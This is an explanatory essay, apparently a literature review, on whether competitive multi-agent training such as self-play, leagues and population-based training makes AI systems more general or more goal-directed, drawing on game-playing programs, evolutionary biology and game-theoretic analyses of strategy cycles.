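# Does competitive multi-agent training produce more general and more agentic AI?

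## What counts as competitive training, and what counts as general or agentic?

In competitive multi-agent training, an AI system learns alongside other systems that gain when it loses. The best-known products of this training are game-playing programs. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which beat the professional Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from records of human games and partly by playing against itself. Some researchers think a system that trains among other learners will become more broadly capable than one that trains alone, and more inclined to pursue goals. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) made the case for broader capability in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They argued that an agent learning alone becomes only as clever as its environment demands, and that people have to build each new environment by hand, whereas other learners keep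 changing the environment as they learn.

Both expectations are hard to test as stated. Competitive training usually also involves varied opponents, rising difficulty and a lot of computation, any of which might produce the effects attributed to competition. "General" and "agentic" also have two meanings each, and in practice a system can meet one without meeting the other.

### Learning a game by trial and error

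In reinforcement learning, a system (the agent) learns by trial and error, so that behaviour followed by reward becomes more likely. The reward is a number. In tic-tac-toe, it could be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, it uses to choose a move given the current board. During training, the agent plays many thousands of games, and after each one the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make the moves of won games more likely. Nobody labels the good moves, so the agent learns only from the outcomes of its games.

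Whether training counts as competitive depends largely on the opponent. Suppose a learner plays a board game against a short script that always fills the first empty square. The script plays the same way in the millionth game as in the first, so to the learner it is as fixed a part of the environment as the board. Once the learner finds a way to beat the script, it has nothing more to learn from playing it. This is single-agent training even though the game has two players, because nothing else in the environment is learning.

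Now put a copy of the learner in the script's place. When the policy gets better at setting up two threats at once, so does the opponent, and the learner suddenly has to defend against a trick it has only just acquired. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum: the challenges arise because the other players keep learning, without anyone designing them. (In a game as small as tic-tac-toe the sequence soon runs out, because perfect play by both sides is a draw.)

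In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the simpler versions by how they pick the opponent. Suppose the training run saves the policy at regular intervals. The simplest version always plays the latest save. Fictitious self-play picks from all the earlier saves with equal probability. Prioritised fictitious self-play weights each save by the learner's record against it. If the learner wins a fraction x of its games against a save, one common weight is 1 − x, so a save it beats nine times in ten gets 0.1 and a save it beats once in ten gets 0.9. Another choice is x(1 − x), which gives both of those saves 0.09 and favours opponents about as strong as the learner, which get 0.25.

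The term "self-play" is also used more loosely. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of planning methods descended from AlphaGo, found that many authors use it for quite different procedures, apparently because it has no standard definition. In single-player problems, it can mean rewarding a policy for beating the score of its own earlier version. The review prefers to call this "self-competition", and the distinction is worth keeping because the policy faces a rising standard but no opponent trying to stop it.

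Competitive training is also not always zero-sum, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to wrestle in a ring. The winner of a bout received 1,000 points and the loser −1,000, but both received −1,000 for a draw, so stalling until a draw was no better than losing.

### Five ingredients that usually come together

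Even self-play at tic-tac-toe combines an opponent that learns with difficulty that adapts to the learner. Bansal and colleagues stress the adaptive difficulty, pointing out that an environment full of agents at any given level is about hard enough for an agent at that level. But difficulty can adapt without a learning opponent. A programmer could take a script that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, have it play at random half the time, and lower that fraction as the learner's results improve, so that the learner always faces a well-matched opponent.

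Variety of opponents is a separate feature, because opponents can differ from one another without changing over time. If a dozen frozen players have different habits, a policy that has fitted itself to one of them will do badly against the others. Variety of tasks means that the problem itself differs, such as tic-tac-toe on a four-by-four board, a version in which three in a row loses, or mazes and arithmetic, where there may be no opponent. Selection within a population means training many learners at once and letting the better ones replace the worse.

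The standard methods combine these ingredients differently.

| Method | Opponent that learns | Adaptive difficulty | Varied opponents | Varied tasks | Selection in a population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play against the latest copy | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Self-play against past copies | Partly: each saved copy is frozen, but the stock keeps growing | Yes | Somewhat, all from one lineage | No | No |
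| League | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not by itself | Optional |
| Population-based training | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself | No | Yes |
| Automatic task generation | Only if the generator also learns | Only if the generator tracks the learner's success | No | Yes | No |

A league is a stored and growing set of varied opponents. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes the standard example, which trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Its main agents play one another and past members of the league, and they most often face the opponents that beat them most. Main exploiters play only the current main agents to find their weaknesses, while league exploiters look for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The exploiters periodically return to their starting point, which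 keeps them from all converging on one style. DeepMind (2019) compared them to a friend who practises with a player to expose that player's flaws and doesn't need to be good against anybody else. A league therefore adds a deliberate variety of opponents to self-play, but it still trains for one game, and the published AlphaStar procedure has no step in which a weak member copies a strong one's network.

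*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced population-based training as a way of tuning learners. Every training run depends on settings that a person would otherwise have to guess, such as how large an adjustment to make after each batch of experience. The method starts many runs side by side with different settings. Each run trains on its own for a while and then compares its score with the others. A run that has fallen behind copies the network and settings of a better one, changes the settings a little at random, and continues training. The run with the best score at the end supplies the finished model. The runs are compared by score and don't fight each other, although the word "population" misleads people into thinking they do.

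The members of the population don't have to interact in this procedure. In one application, members translated English into German and were scored on how closely their output matched reference translations. They competed only as pupils do when a school ranks them on the same exam, since no member's output made the task harder for another. Another application was the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. These two networks compete inside each member of the population, while the procedure tunes the members. Designers can also let members play each other, which gives the system both selection and learning opponents. An experiment that adds both at once cannot show which of them helped.

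Automatic task generation uses a program to write training tasks, which addresses what Leibo and colleagues call the "problem problem", the labour of producing enough interesting environments to train on. A program that draws tasks at random supplies only variety. If it tracks the solver's success rate and aims for tasks that are hard but possible, it also adapts the difficulty. The boundary with competitive training becomes rather blurry once the generator is itself a learner whose reward depends on how the solver fares. Such a generator is an opponent if it is rewarded whenever the solver fails, but closer to a teacher if it is rewarded for the solver's progress.

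### A general method or a general system

People call AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for chess, shogi and Go, "general", and its training method is general. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the same algorithm with the same settings learned all three games, though a separate network had to be trained for each. A general system would be one trained network that does many things. The code that trained a tic-tac-toe network can train a new one for Connect Four, but the finished tic-tac-toe network takes only nine squares as input, so it can't process Connect Four's forty-two.

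Histories of the field can easily confuse the two senses of "general". *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, presents the path from hand-written rules to self-play as progress toward "somewhat more general intelligence". The method clearly became more general along that path, since it needs less and less knowledge of the particular game. This doesn't establish that any single player became more general, which the claim about competitive training requires.

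Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate the generality of AI systems on a scale from level 1 to level 5. A level 1 system masters one task, with no transfer even to closely related tasks. Transfer usually means better performance on one task because of training on another. They put AlphaGo at level 1. A level 2 system masters a family of tasks, such as board games, and a level 5 system masters the full range of human cognitive tasks.

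A scale of breadth doesn't show whether a network can handle tasks it wasn't trained on. A network that has trained on fifty games and can play all fifty is broad, but its breadth may come only from the list of training games. The stronger claim for competitive training is that it produces competence across tasks and opponents that the network never met in training. Testing the network on a game outside the original fifty would be more informative about this claim. Researchers call a task that they keep out of training for this purpose a held-out task.

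### Two senses of "agentic"

In the AI industry, "agentic" mostly describes systems that work through long tasks on their own, such as a program that takes a bug report and spends hours searching the code, writing a fix and running the tests. A natural measure of this is how long a task the system can finish without help, judged by the time a person would need for it. Safety researchers often mean goal-directedness, which is how far a system's behaviour is explained by its steering toward some outcome.

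*The ground of optimization* describes steering in physical terms. An optimising system moves predictably toward a small set of target states from many different starting points, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. We can test a tic-tac-toe player for this by starting it from unusual positions, or removing one of its pieces mid-game, and checking whether it still gets three in a row. A player that steers will recover if the position allows it, whereas one that has memorised a few openings will fail.

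Working alone for a long time and steering toward a goal can each occur without the other. An overnight payroll script runs unsupervised for hours but stops if a file it needs is renamed. The tic-tac-toe player steers persistently toward a win, but its game lasts at most nine moves. Definitions of agency tend to combine the two, and sometimes add other properties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy, effect on the world, complexity of goals and generality as four dimensions of agency. If generality is counted as part of agency, then asking whether competition makes systems both more general and more agentic counts some of the same evidence twice. The dimensions need separate treatment because a system can rank higher than another on one and lower on the next, as AlphaGo does against ChatGPT-3.5 in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings for autonomy and generality.

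Skill also complicates measurement, because a stronger player wins more often whether or not it is more single-minded. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025) therefore defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measures it against what the system could have done with full use of its abilities. On this definition, a poor player that uses all its ability to try to win is fully goal-directed. However, the definition takes the goal as given, so a system could strongly pursue an outcome that nobody assigned to it and would be scored only as neglecting its task.

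*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more basic objection, concluding that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively at all. One reason is that the same behaviour fits many goals. A tennis player who wins may have been trying to win, to win by a margin, or to win within a certain time, and the score will not always show which. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to infer a system's true goal from its behaviour, but less of a problem for comparing systems. An experimenter can choose an outcome in advance, disturb two systems in the same way, and record which one gets back on course towards it more often, without determining either system's true goal.

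### What a fair comparison requires

To attribute an effect to competition, an experiment needs a competitive run and a single-agent run that are otherwise as similar as possible. Both should use networks of the same size and design and begin from the same starting model. The single-agent run also has to include any help the competitive agents get besides competition, which makes matching the runs harder because few competitive systems learn purely by competing. AlphaStar's agents first learned to imitate human games, and Bansal and colleagues rewarded their simulated bodies for things like standing and moving forward during roughly the first tenth of training, after which the reward depended on wins and losses.

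Comparisons with competitive training most easily go wrong on computation, because the opponents have to learn too. The AlphaStar league trained twelve agents, each on 32 of Google's specialised chips, for 44 days. That makes about 16,900 chip-days, against 1,408 for any one agent. The league existed to produce three main agents, and dividing the total among them gives each four times the computation used in its own training. A lone learner with 32 chips for 44 days would therefore have only a quarter of the computation needed for a matched control. Population-based training raises the same issue. A population of twenty should be compared with the best of twenty independent runs, since the best of twenty will beat a single run by luck alone. Matching the total may not be enough either, because a lone learner that has learned all it can from its environment gains nothing from more chips. Results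 at several amounts of computation would show whether it had stopped learning or needed more computation.

Training the lone learner against one weak script would remove the learning opponent, the adaptive difficulty and the variety all at once. A better control saves every opponent from a competitive run and trains a fresh learner against them in the same order. That learner meets the same range of opponents at about the same pace, but they no longer adapt to what it does. If the competitive run still does better than this control, that is good evidence that rivalry itself helps.

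Finally, both systems need tests on tasks that neither has trained on, and the score that decided which members of a population survived cannot also serve as the final test. New opponents are a weaker test than new tasks. Vinyals and colleagues kept a set of validation agents out of the league, each trained to follow a particular human strategy, and tested the main agents against them. This measured how well the main agents handled unfamiliar StarCraft opponents, but testing whether competition had made them more general would require tasks other than StarCraft.

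## Why would rivalry produce general ability, and does evolution support the idea?

People expected competition to make AI systems more general before there was any good test of the idea. The expectation rests on an argument about what keeps a learner learning and on an analogy with evolution, since some biologists attribute the growth of primate intelligence to rivalry. The argument gives good reason to expect rivals to push each other toward harder problems, but weaker reason to expect them to develop broader ability. The biology supports the claim about broader ability less than people tend to assume.

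### Why an equal rival keeps a learner learning

Leibo and colleagues begin their manifesto with someone alone at a 19-by-19 Go board, placing black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best plan is to run stones all along the edge, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. Then a second player begins placing a white stone after each black one. The white stones block Black's walls, and the puzzle becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

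"Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction" defines intelligence as the ability to adapt to many different complex environments. For a lone learner, people have to build those environments by hand, which limits how intelligent it can become. The paper calls this the "problem problem". Evolution produced intelligence without a designer, and the paper suggests this was possible because species are part of one another's environment. For example, early photosynthesising organisms released most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and later organisms evolved to depend on it.

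Two agents that learn together have the same effect on each other. Suppose a goalkeeper has learned that a certain striker always shoots to the left. If the striker starts shooting to the right, the goalkeeper has to learn a new dive. Reinforcement learning programs normally spend some of their time on actions that look inferior, in case one turns out better than expected. The goalkeeper can keep doing whatever currently works best, because the striker's changes will force him into new situations. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". Deciding to dive to the right is easy, but doing it well takes footwork that the goalkeeper never had a reason to practise. Leibo and colleagues expect new skills to appear as agents learn things like this footwork.

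The rival's strength matters because the learner learns only from wins and losses. A beginner who plays a grandmaster loses whatever he does, so he can't tell from the results which of his moves were better. The result of an even match carries one bit of information, while that of a match one side wins 99 times in 100 carries about 0.08 bits. A copy of the learner is always "neither too strong nor too weak", as Leibo and colleagues put it.

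The manifesto also explains how solving one problem can lead to the next, and this explanation relies on cooperation as much as on rivalry. For example, villagers who share a fishing ground each gain by catching a little more, but if they all do so, the fish run out. They can agree on a limit and punish anyone who exceeds it, but punishing takes effort, and each villager would rather leave it to the others. If they hire watchmen, someone has to supervise them. Leibo and colleagues argue that such problems can keep growing in scope and complexity. Their argument is therefore about social life in general, and competition is only part of it.

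### From harder problems to broader ability

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who then directed its research, had made a bolder version of the argument two years earlier, in an update he sent to Elon Musk and others on 12 June 2017. OpenAI (2024) published the update during its legal dispute with Musk. Under the heading "Self play as a key path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), Sutskever called self-play among several agents "magical". He wrote that agents of any ability give one another exactly the right level of challenge, which they can meet only by outsmarting the competition. He compared them to children, who find each other's company challenging, and thought the same would hold for superintelligences. He concluded that the solution to self-play is to become more and more intelligent, "without bound".

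A month later he guessed that within about four years computers might be fast enough for an overnight experiment to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. He guessed that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments in a competitive multi-agent simulation. In a 2018 talk, he added that self-play is also practical because it turns computation into training data, which is harder to get (Hart, 2018, *Ilya Sutskever's Talk Transcript at ScaledML 2018*).

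This explains why the challenge keeps getting harder, but not why it should get broader. Two evenly matched sprinters who train together for ten years will both run faster, but the training won't teach them to swim. The argument for breadth in Sutskever's email depends on the word "outsmarting", which assumes that the way to beat a rival is to be more intelligent. But a learner adopts whatever improvement wins more games, which could be a quicker reaction or a well-rehearsed opening. Rivalry should produce breadth only where winning requires many different abilities. The contest then determines which abilities are needed, and the rival supplies the pressure to acquire them.

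Sutskever treated this as an open problem himself. The July email lists several ideas that AGI still lacked, and the first is how a system can use its understanding of one thing to learn another, which is the problem of transfer. In the 2018 talk he said he had hoped to take agents out of self-play and adapt them to some useful task, but that nobody had yet done it. (OpenAI later tried something similar with agents trained at hide-and-seek.)

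By November 2025 he had become more sceptical. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that self-play as people had practised it was "too narrow", because it develops only skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategising. He thought it had survived in related forms, such as training in which one model looks for mistakes in another's work. He also said that competitors naturally try to be different, and that competition "loves specialization", in markets and in evolution. This was partly a prediction about AI companies, but the 2017 argument depends on nearly the opposite claim. If rivals avoid each other by finding separate niches, competition may produce a varied population whose members are each rather narrow.

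Leibo and colleagues ask whether autocurricula generate enough diversity and answer "Perhaps not", because rivals can keep learning and forgetting the same tricks. They also point out that nothing in the mechanism is special to humans, so it should apply just as well to other animals, which have had rivals for as long as we have. They suggest that humans differ in having an exceptionally long cultural memory, which lets innovations build on one another. If they are right, competition alone is not enough to produce anything like human intelligence. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, separately extends the case for competition from abilities to goals.

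### Arms races in nature

Comparisons with evolution often start from the Red Queen hypothesis. The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed it in *A New Evolutionary Law* (1973) to explain why, in the fossil record, old lineages within a given group of organisms seemed to die out about as often as young ones. If lineages got steadily better at surviving, the old ones should have been safer. Van Valen argued that an improvement in one species makes life harder for the species around it, so all of them have to keep evolving to hold their position. The name comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, in which the Red Queen tells Alice that she has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

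The Red Queen hypothesis is an awkward precedent for the idea that rivalry produces general ability. It predicts endless change, but Van Valen proposed it to explain why lineages did not become better at surviving over time.

In *Arms races between and within species* (1979), Richard Dawkins and John Krebs described evolutionary arms races, in which an adaptation on one side favours a counter-adaptation on the other, which in turn favours a further adaptation on the first. The stakes can be unequal. A rabbit that loses a race with a fox dies, while a fox that loses misses a meal, so selection for speed acts more strongly on rabbits. Dawkins and Krebs also distinguished races between attackers and defenders from races between similar competitors, such as males fighting over mates. Self-play in a board game resembles a race between similar competitors, since both players have the same goal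 and the same means of reaching it.

Most evolutionary arms races produce specialised traits. The rough-skinned newt of western North America carries enough nerve poison to kill a person, and some of the garter snakes that eat it have evolved nerves that the poison hardly affects. Neither animal has become more intelligent as a result. Forest trees have evolved tall trunks by competing for light. They are perhaps a closer match to self-play, because each tree competes with neighbours of about its own height, and the challenge rises as the neighbours grow.

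The argument that rivalry produces general ability needs an arms race in intelligence, and the social intelligence hypothesis describes one. Nicholas Humphrey proposed an early version in *The social function of intellect* (1976). In Leibo and colleagues' summary, individuals in a group gain by manipulating others to climb the dominance hierarchy. Cleverer companions are harder to manipulate, so selection favours still more cleverness, until anatomy prevents the brain from growing. Sutskever used the same idea in a 2017 talk. According to the forum post *An observation on self-play*, he said that the main threat to early humans was "less the lion and more the other humans", and joked that at least one scientific paper supported him.

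Robin Dunbar provided the best-known evidence in the 1990s, when he found that primate species living in larger groups tended to have higher neocortex ratios. The ratio is the volume of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The correlation doesn't show that rivalry was responsible, because a larger group contains more allies to keep track of and more companions to learn from, as well as more rivals. In many multi-agent AI experiments, too, several possible causes change together.

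### Do rivals or diets explain large brains?

Later work put the correlation in doubt. DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, used data on more than 140 species, compared with up to 43 in older studies, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *What Really Made Primate Brains So Big?*. They controlled for body size, since large animals have large brains, and for shared ancestry, since closely related species may have large brains only because their common ancestor did. With these controls, diet predicted brain size, but several measures of sociality did not. Fruit-eating species had larger brains than leaf-eating ones.

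Eating fruit might favour larger brains because fruit is harder to find than leaves. Or brains could have grown for some other reason and then required richer food. *Whatever you want* (2019) lists both possibilities and concludes that inconsistent results are the rule in the study of primate brain evolution.

The results since then fit that description fairly well. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) based the conclusion in its title on the largest sample at the time. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) found consistent links between brain size and ecology in primates, especially diet, and some support for sociality. In carnivores, the evidence pointed to ecology, most notably home-range size.

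The answer may also depend on the part of the brain. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* (2024) compared eleven social and ecological variables. For the frontal pole, a region involved in planning and self-control, population density mattered about as much as the distance a species travels each day, a rough measure of how demanding its foraging is. For the brain as a whole, population density mattered much less. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* (2015), however, calls the evidence for ecology's role in human brain evolution relatively weak, and describes population density as a much better predictor of skull capacity than climate or parasites.

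Correlations across living species can't settle what happened in one lineage millions of years ago. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, therefore built a mathematical model. Each simulated female divides her energy between brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. The brain uses a lot of energy, but it lets her learn skills that help her obtain more. She obtains energy by meeting four types of challenge, on her own or with and against others of her age. González-Forero and Gardner ran the model with many mixtures of challenges and looked for the one that best reproduced the adult brain and body sizes of each human species.

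| Type of challenge | Example | Best fit for modern humans | Best fit for Neanderthals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | Foraging alone | 60% | 80% |
| Cooperative | Foraging with a partner | 30% | 20% |
| Competition between individuals | Outwitting a peer | About 0% | 0% |
| Competition between groups | Two peers outwitting two others | 10% | 0% |

The shares for competition are low because it tended to produce animals unlike modern humans. Competition between individuals could enlarge the brain under some assumptions, but it also made energy harder to get, which left bodies too small. Cooperation reduced brain size, since individuals could rely on a partner's skills instead of acquiring their own.

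Arms races in brain size occurred in some runs, where fairly frequent competition between groups was combined with a lot of cooperation, but they didn't produce stable large brains. Once competitors had large brains, energy became so hard to obtain that growing a larger brain was no longer an advantage, and individuals reproduced early instead. Brain size then cycled or collapsed. A beginner playing a grandmaster has a similar problem. Animals have to face whatever rivals they meet, without the evenly matched opponent that the designer guarantees in self-play.

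The 60:30:10 split is the setting at which the model fits best, not a measurement of prehistoric life. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, knew of no data on how early humans divided their time that could check it. They compared an updated version of the model with fossils and found some clear misfits. In the simulation, Neanderthal brains reach full size too early, and *Homo habilis* brains swing between about 400 grams and almost a kilogram before settling down. In the updated model, selection acts only on fertility, and larger brains evolve as a by-product because of the way the two traits develop together.

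The model could also easily underestimate the value of outwitting rivals. It includes only skills for obtaining energy, so a clever rival matters only by making food harder to get, whereas Humphrey's rivals also compete for rank and mates. Still, the model undermines the idea that arms races between individuals are the obvious explanation for human intelligence. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024) attributes the expansion to more ecological challenges together with learning that remains useful as skill increases. Accumulated culture is one possible reason learning remains useful, and Leibo and colleagues thought autocurricula needed a similar cultural memory.

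Brain size is only a rough measure of general ability. Even if we knew that competition between people had tripled the size of the human brain, we still wouldn't know whether human thinking became so broad because of that competition or because of the variety of things people had to do.

### Evolution inside computers

Simulated evolution allows a more direct test, because an experimenter can run it with and without rivals. W. Daniel Hillis did so in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure* (1990), using sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of comparisons that should sort any list of numbers. Each comparison swaps the numbers in two given positions if they are out of order. The aim is to use as few comparisons as possible. For 16 numbers, the best network that people had designed used 60.

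Hillis evolved sorting networks by scoring them on test lists and recombining the better ones. Fully checking a network that sorts 16 numbers takes 65,536 lists of zeros and ones, so he tested each network on only a sample. Without rivals, the best network used 65 comparisons. He then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a small set of test lists that scored well when the network it was tested against failed to sort them. With these parasites, the best network used 61 comparisons.

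The parasites helped by exploiting common weaknesses, which made it harder for the population to settle on a mediocre design. They also meant that little testing time went to lists every network could already sort. This is good evidence that an adapting adversary can improve a search, but the evolved network could only sort lists of 16 numbers.

Karl Sims's virtual creatures showed more variety. In *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (1994), he evolved bodies made of jointed blocks together with the circuits that controlled them, in populations of about 300 over roughly 100 generations. Two creatures started on either side of a cube, and each one's score depended on how close it ended up to the cube compared with its opponent. Some lunged for the cube and folded their limbs around it, while others blocked the opponent or knocked the cube out of its reach. Such different solutions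 to one simple contest support Sutskever's point that simple rules can produce complicated play. But inventive bodies didn't depend on rivalry, because in *Evolving Virtual Creatures*, also from 1994, Sims had used no opponents to evolve swimmers, walkers and creatures that followed a light. The variety in the cube contest was also spread across the population, and each creature was adapted to its own way of getting the cube.

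A recent experiment comes closer to testing generality. In *Digital Red Queen*, a project of MIT and the Tokyo company Sakana AI, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model evolve programs for Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more programs, called warriors, share a memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction each. The aim is to make opponents crash, and a warrior can overwrite any cell, including an opponent's code. The warriors still running at each moment share the points for it. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through a battle, it ends with 0.5 points and the survivor with 1.5.

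The experiment began with fixed opponents. For each of 294 human-written warriors, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini spent 1,000 steps modifying programs to compete against it, while a selection procedure kept the promising ones. Of the human warriors, 96.3% lost to or drew with at least one of the resulting specialists. But an average specialist beat or drew with only 27.9% of the human warriors, so most had apparently learned to exploit one particular opponent.

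Kumar and colleagues then started 96 runs, each from a different human warrior. Each round evolved a program to beat that warrior and the winners of all earlier rounds. They tested each round's winner one-on-one against 317 human warriors that had played no part in the evolution. The average share that the winners beat or drew with rose over the rounds, so they became more robust to unfamiliar opponents. One winner beat 80.1% of the human warriors and drew with another 4.4%, but Kumar and colleagues chose it as a strong example, so its results aren't comparable with the 27.9% average for specialists.

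Warriors from different runs also came to behave more alike, though their source code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues measured each warrior's behaviour by its scores against all the human opponents, and these profiles drew closer together across the 96 runs. They compare this to convergent evolution in biology, where mammals and insects evolved eyes separately to meet similar needs. The effect was weak and shows up only when many runs are averaged. At the observed rate, full convergence would take an exponentially growing number of rounds.

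The warriors may have converged on a robust tactic more than a versatile skill. The highest-scoring programs tended to launch many parallel processes, so that an opponent had to stop every one of them to win. This works against many kinds of opponent without having to recognise them, but there is no reason to expect it to help with anything outside Core War.

It is also unclear how much of the robustness came from rivalry. The earlier winners were frozen, so no opponent adapted while a new warrior was evolving. Robustness rose even when each round used only the latest winner as its target, which suggests that a changing opponent can help without a large collection of them. Including up to ten past winners as targets did, however, cut the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%. Each round could also build on programs from earlier rounds, so later warriors came from a much longer search.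 In addition, the selection procedure was designed to preserve programs with different behaviours, and results got worse when Kumar and colleagues removed that feature. They did not run a search of the same total length against a fixed, varied set of human-written warriors, which would have separated the benefit of successive rivals from that of variety and extra computation.

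## Does learning against rivals lead to steady progress or to cycles?

A learner can beat its previous version every time and still end up no stronger than when it started. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example, and Kumar and colleagues counted cycles of the same kind among their Core War programs. But in Go, plain self-play kept producing better players for weeks. Whether a learner improves or cycles depends partly on the game and partly on which opponents it trains against.

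### Beating the last version is not enough

Suppose a learner trains at rock-paper-scissors, and each new version plays the move that beats the previous version. The first plays rock, the second paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version wins every game against the one before it, but after three million updates the learner is back at rock and still loses every game to an opponent who plays paper.

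The learner's versions over the whole training run, taken together, make a better strategy than its latest version. On average they play each of the three moves a third of the time, and a player who chooses at random in those proportions breaks even on average against any opponent. When both players do this, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. But training ends with a single version, which plays only one of the moves.

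### Separating skill from matchups

Most games mix skill with rock-paper-scissors effects. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) gives a way to separate the two. For example, player A might beat player B in 85% of their games, B might beat player C in 85%, and C might beat A in 55%. The table shows each player's win rate as percentage points above or below 50.

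| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +35 | −5 | +10 |
| B | −35 | 0 | +35 | 0 |
| C | +5 | −35 | 0 | −10 |

P_ij is the entry in row i and column j. Player i's strength, f_i, is the average of row i. The part of the result due to the difference in strength is f_i − f_j, which game theorists call the transitive part. The remainder, P_ij − (f_i − f_j), is the cyclic part.

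| Pairing | Result | Skill | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +35 | +10 | +25 |
| B against C | +35 | +10 | +25 |
| C against A | +5 | −20 | +25 |

On skill alone, C would win only 30% of its games against A, but the cyclic part adds 25 percentage points, raising its win rate to 55%. A learner that accepts any new version that beats the latest one could therefore go from C to B to A, and then back to C, the weakest of the three.

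Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every symmetric zero-sum game splits into these two parts. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) applies the same split to any table of such results. But the strengths depend on who is in the table. If two more copies of B join, A's strength rises from 10 to 20 and C's falls from −10 to −20, although nobody plays differently.

In a purely transitive game, a version that beats the latest one also beats all the earlier ones, so self-play works. In a game with a large cyclic part, where strategies beat one another in a loop as in rock-paper-scissors, an agent's strength depends heavily on its opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide ten coins among three areas. Whoever puts more coins on an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. With the same training budget for every method,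 the final agent from self-play did worst. When they counted every agent self-play had produced, it slightly outperformed two of the three alternatives, so the earlier agents had learned much that the final one lacked. In a second, related game, self-play still came last when all its agents were counted, but by a smaller margin.

### Games shaped like spinning tops

Self-play would rarely make progress if cycles were equally common at every level of play. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that in the games people enjoy, cycles are most common at middle levels of skill. They pictured the ways to play a game arranged by skill from bottom to top, with the width at each height showing how many styles beat one another in cycles. At the bottom are a few strategies that reliably lose. The middle is wide because it contains many styles,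 each with its own strengths and weaknesses. The shape narrows near the top because very strong players have few weaknesses left for a particular style to exploit.

The middle can be very wide. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each of which beats the next. In their proof, each player begins by placing stones on its own half of the board in a pattern that encodes an identity number. Both players then look up in a fixed table which of them should win, and the other loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including an enormous cycle. Even tic-tac-toe allows any pattern of wins and losses among 47 strategies. No sensible person would play this way, but a learning algorithm starts without knowing how to play sensibly.

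The spinning top also predicts that a learner needs as many opponents as there are styles at its current level of skill, or at the widest level if it starts below that. Suppose a level has ten styles, and the learner trains against five of them. A new policy can beat all five and still be at the same level, as one of the other five styles. If the learner trains against all ten, any policy that beats every one of them must come from a higher level. A learner that starts higher up, because it has imitated people or can search ahead, needs fewer opponents.

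Czarnecki and colleagues checked this on nine real games, using about 1,000 players for a typical game. The players were mostly search programs of varying depth, including some that tried to lose. A simple learning procedure started with a population of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the current population on average. The procedure cycled when the population was small, but above a critical size it reached the best players in almost every game. Some artificial games behaved differently. In one purely cyclic game no population was large enough, and in Blotto the number of styles kept growing with skill.

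Games between people fit the account fairly well. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same shape in online chess records, and the groups of strategies at any one level were never much larger than 50. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess, where cycles were most common among players who won between 40% and 60% of their games. Nobody can calculate the critical size for a large game without exploring every way it could be played.

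This is encouraging for anyone who wants a strong player. But the account also predicts that useful styles within one game become less varied as players improve, which gives less reason to think that rivalry keeps producing new kinds of ability.

### Training against a whole population

Fictitious play, a method from 1951, trains each new version of a player against all the earlier ones. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of these versions approaches a Nash equilibrium. If each version is trained only against the latest one, the average may not be an equilibrium. With only A, B and C available, a learner trained this way would use each a third of the time, and a player who always chose A would beat that mixture. The equilibrium uses A and C seven times in fifteen each, and B once in fifteen. It uses C often, even though C is the weakest on average, because C is the only option that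 beats A.

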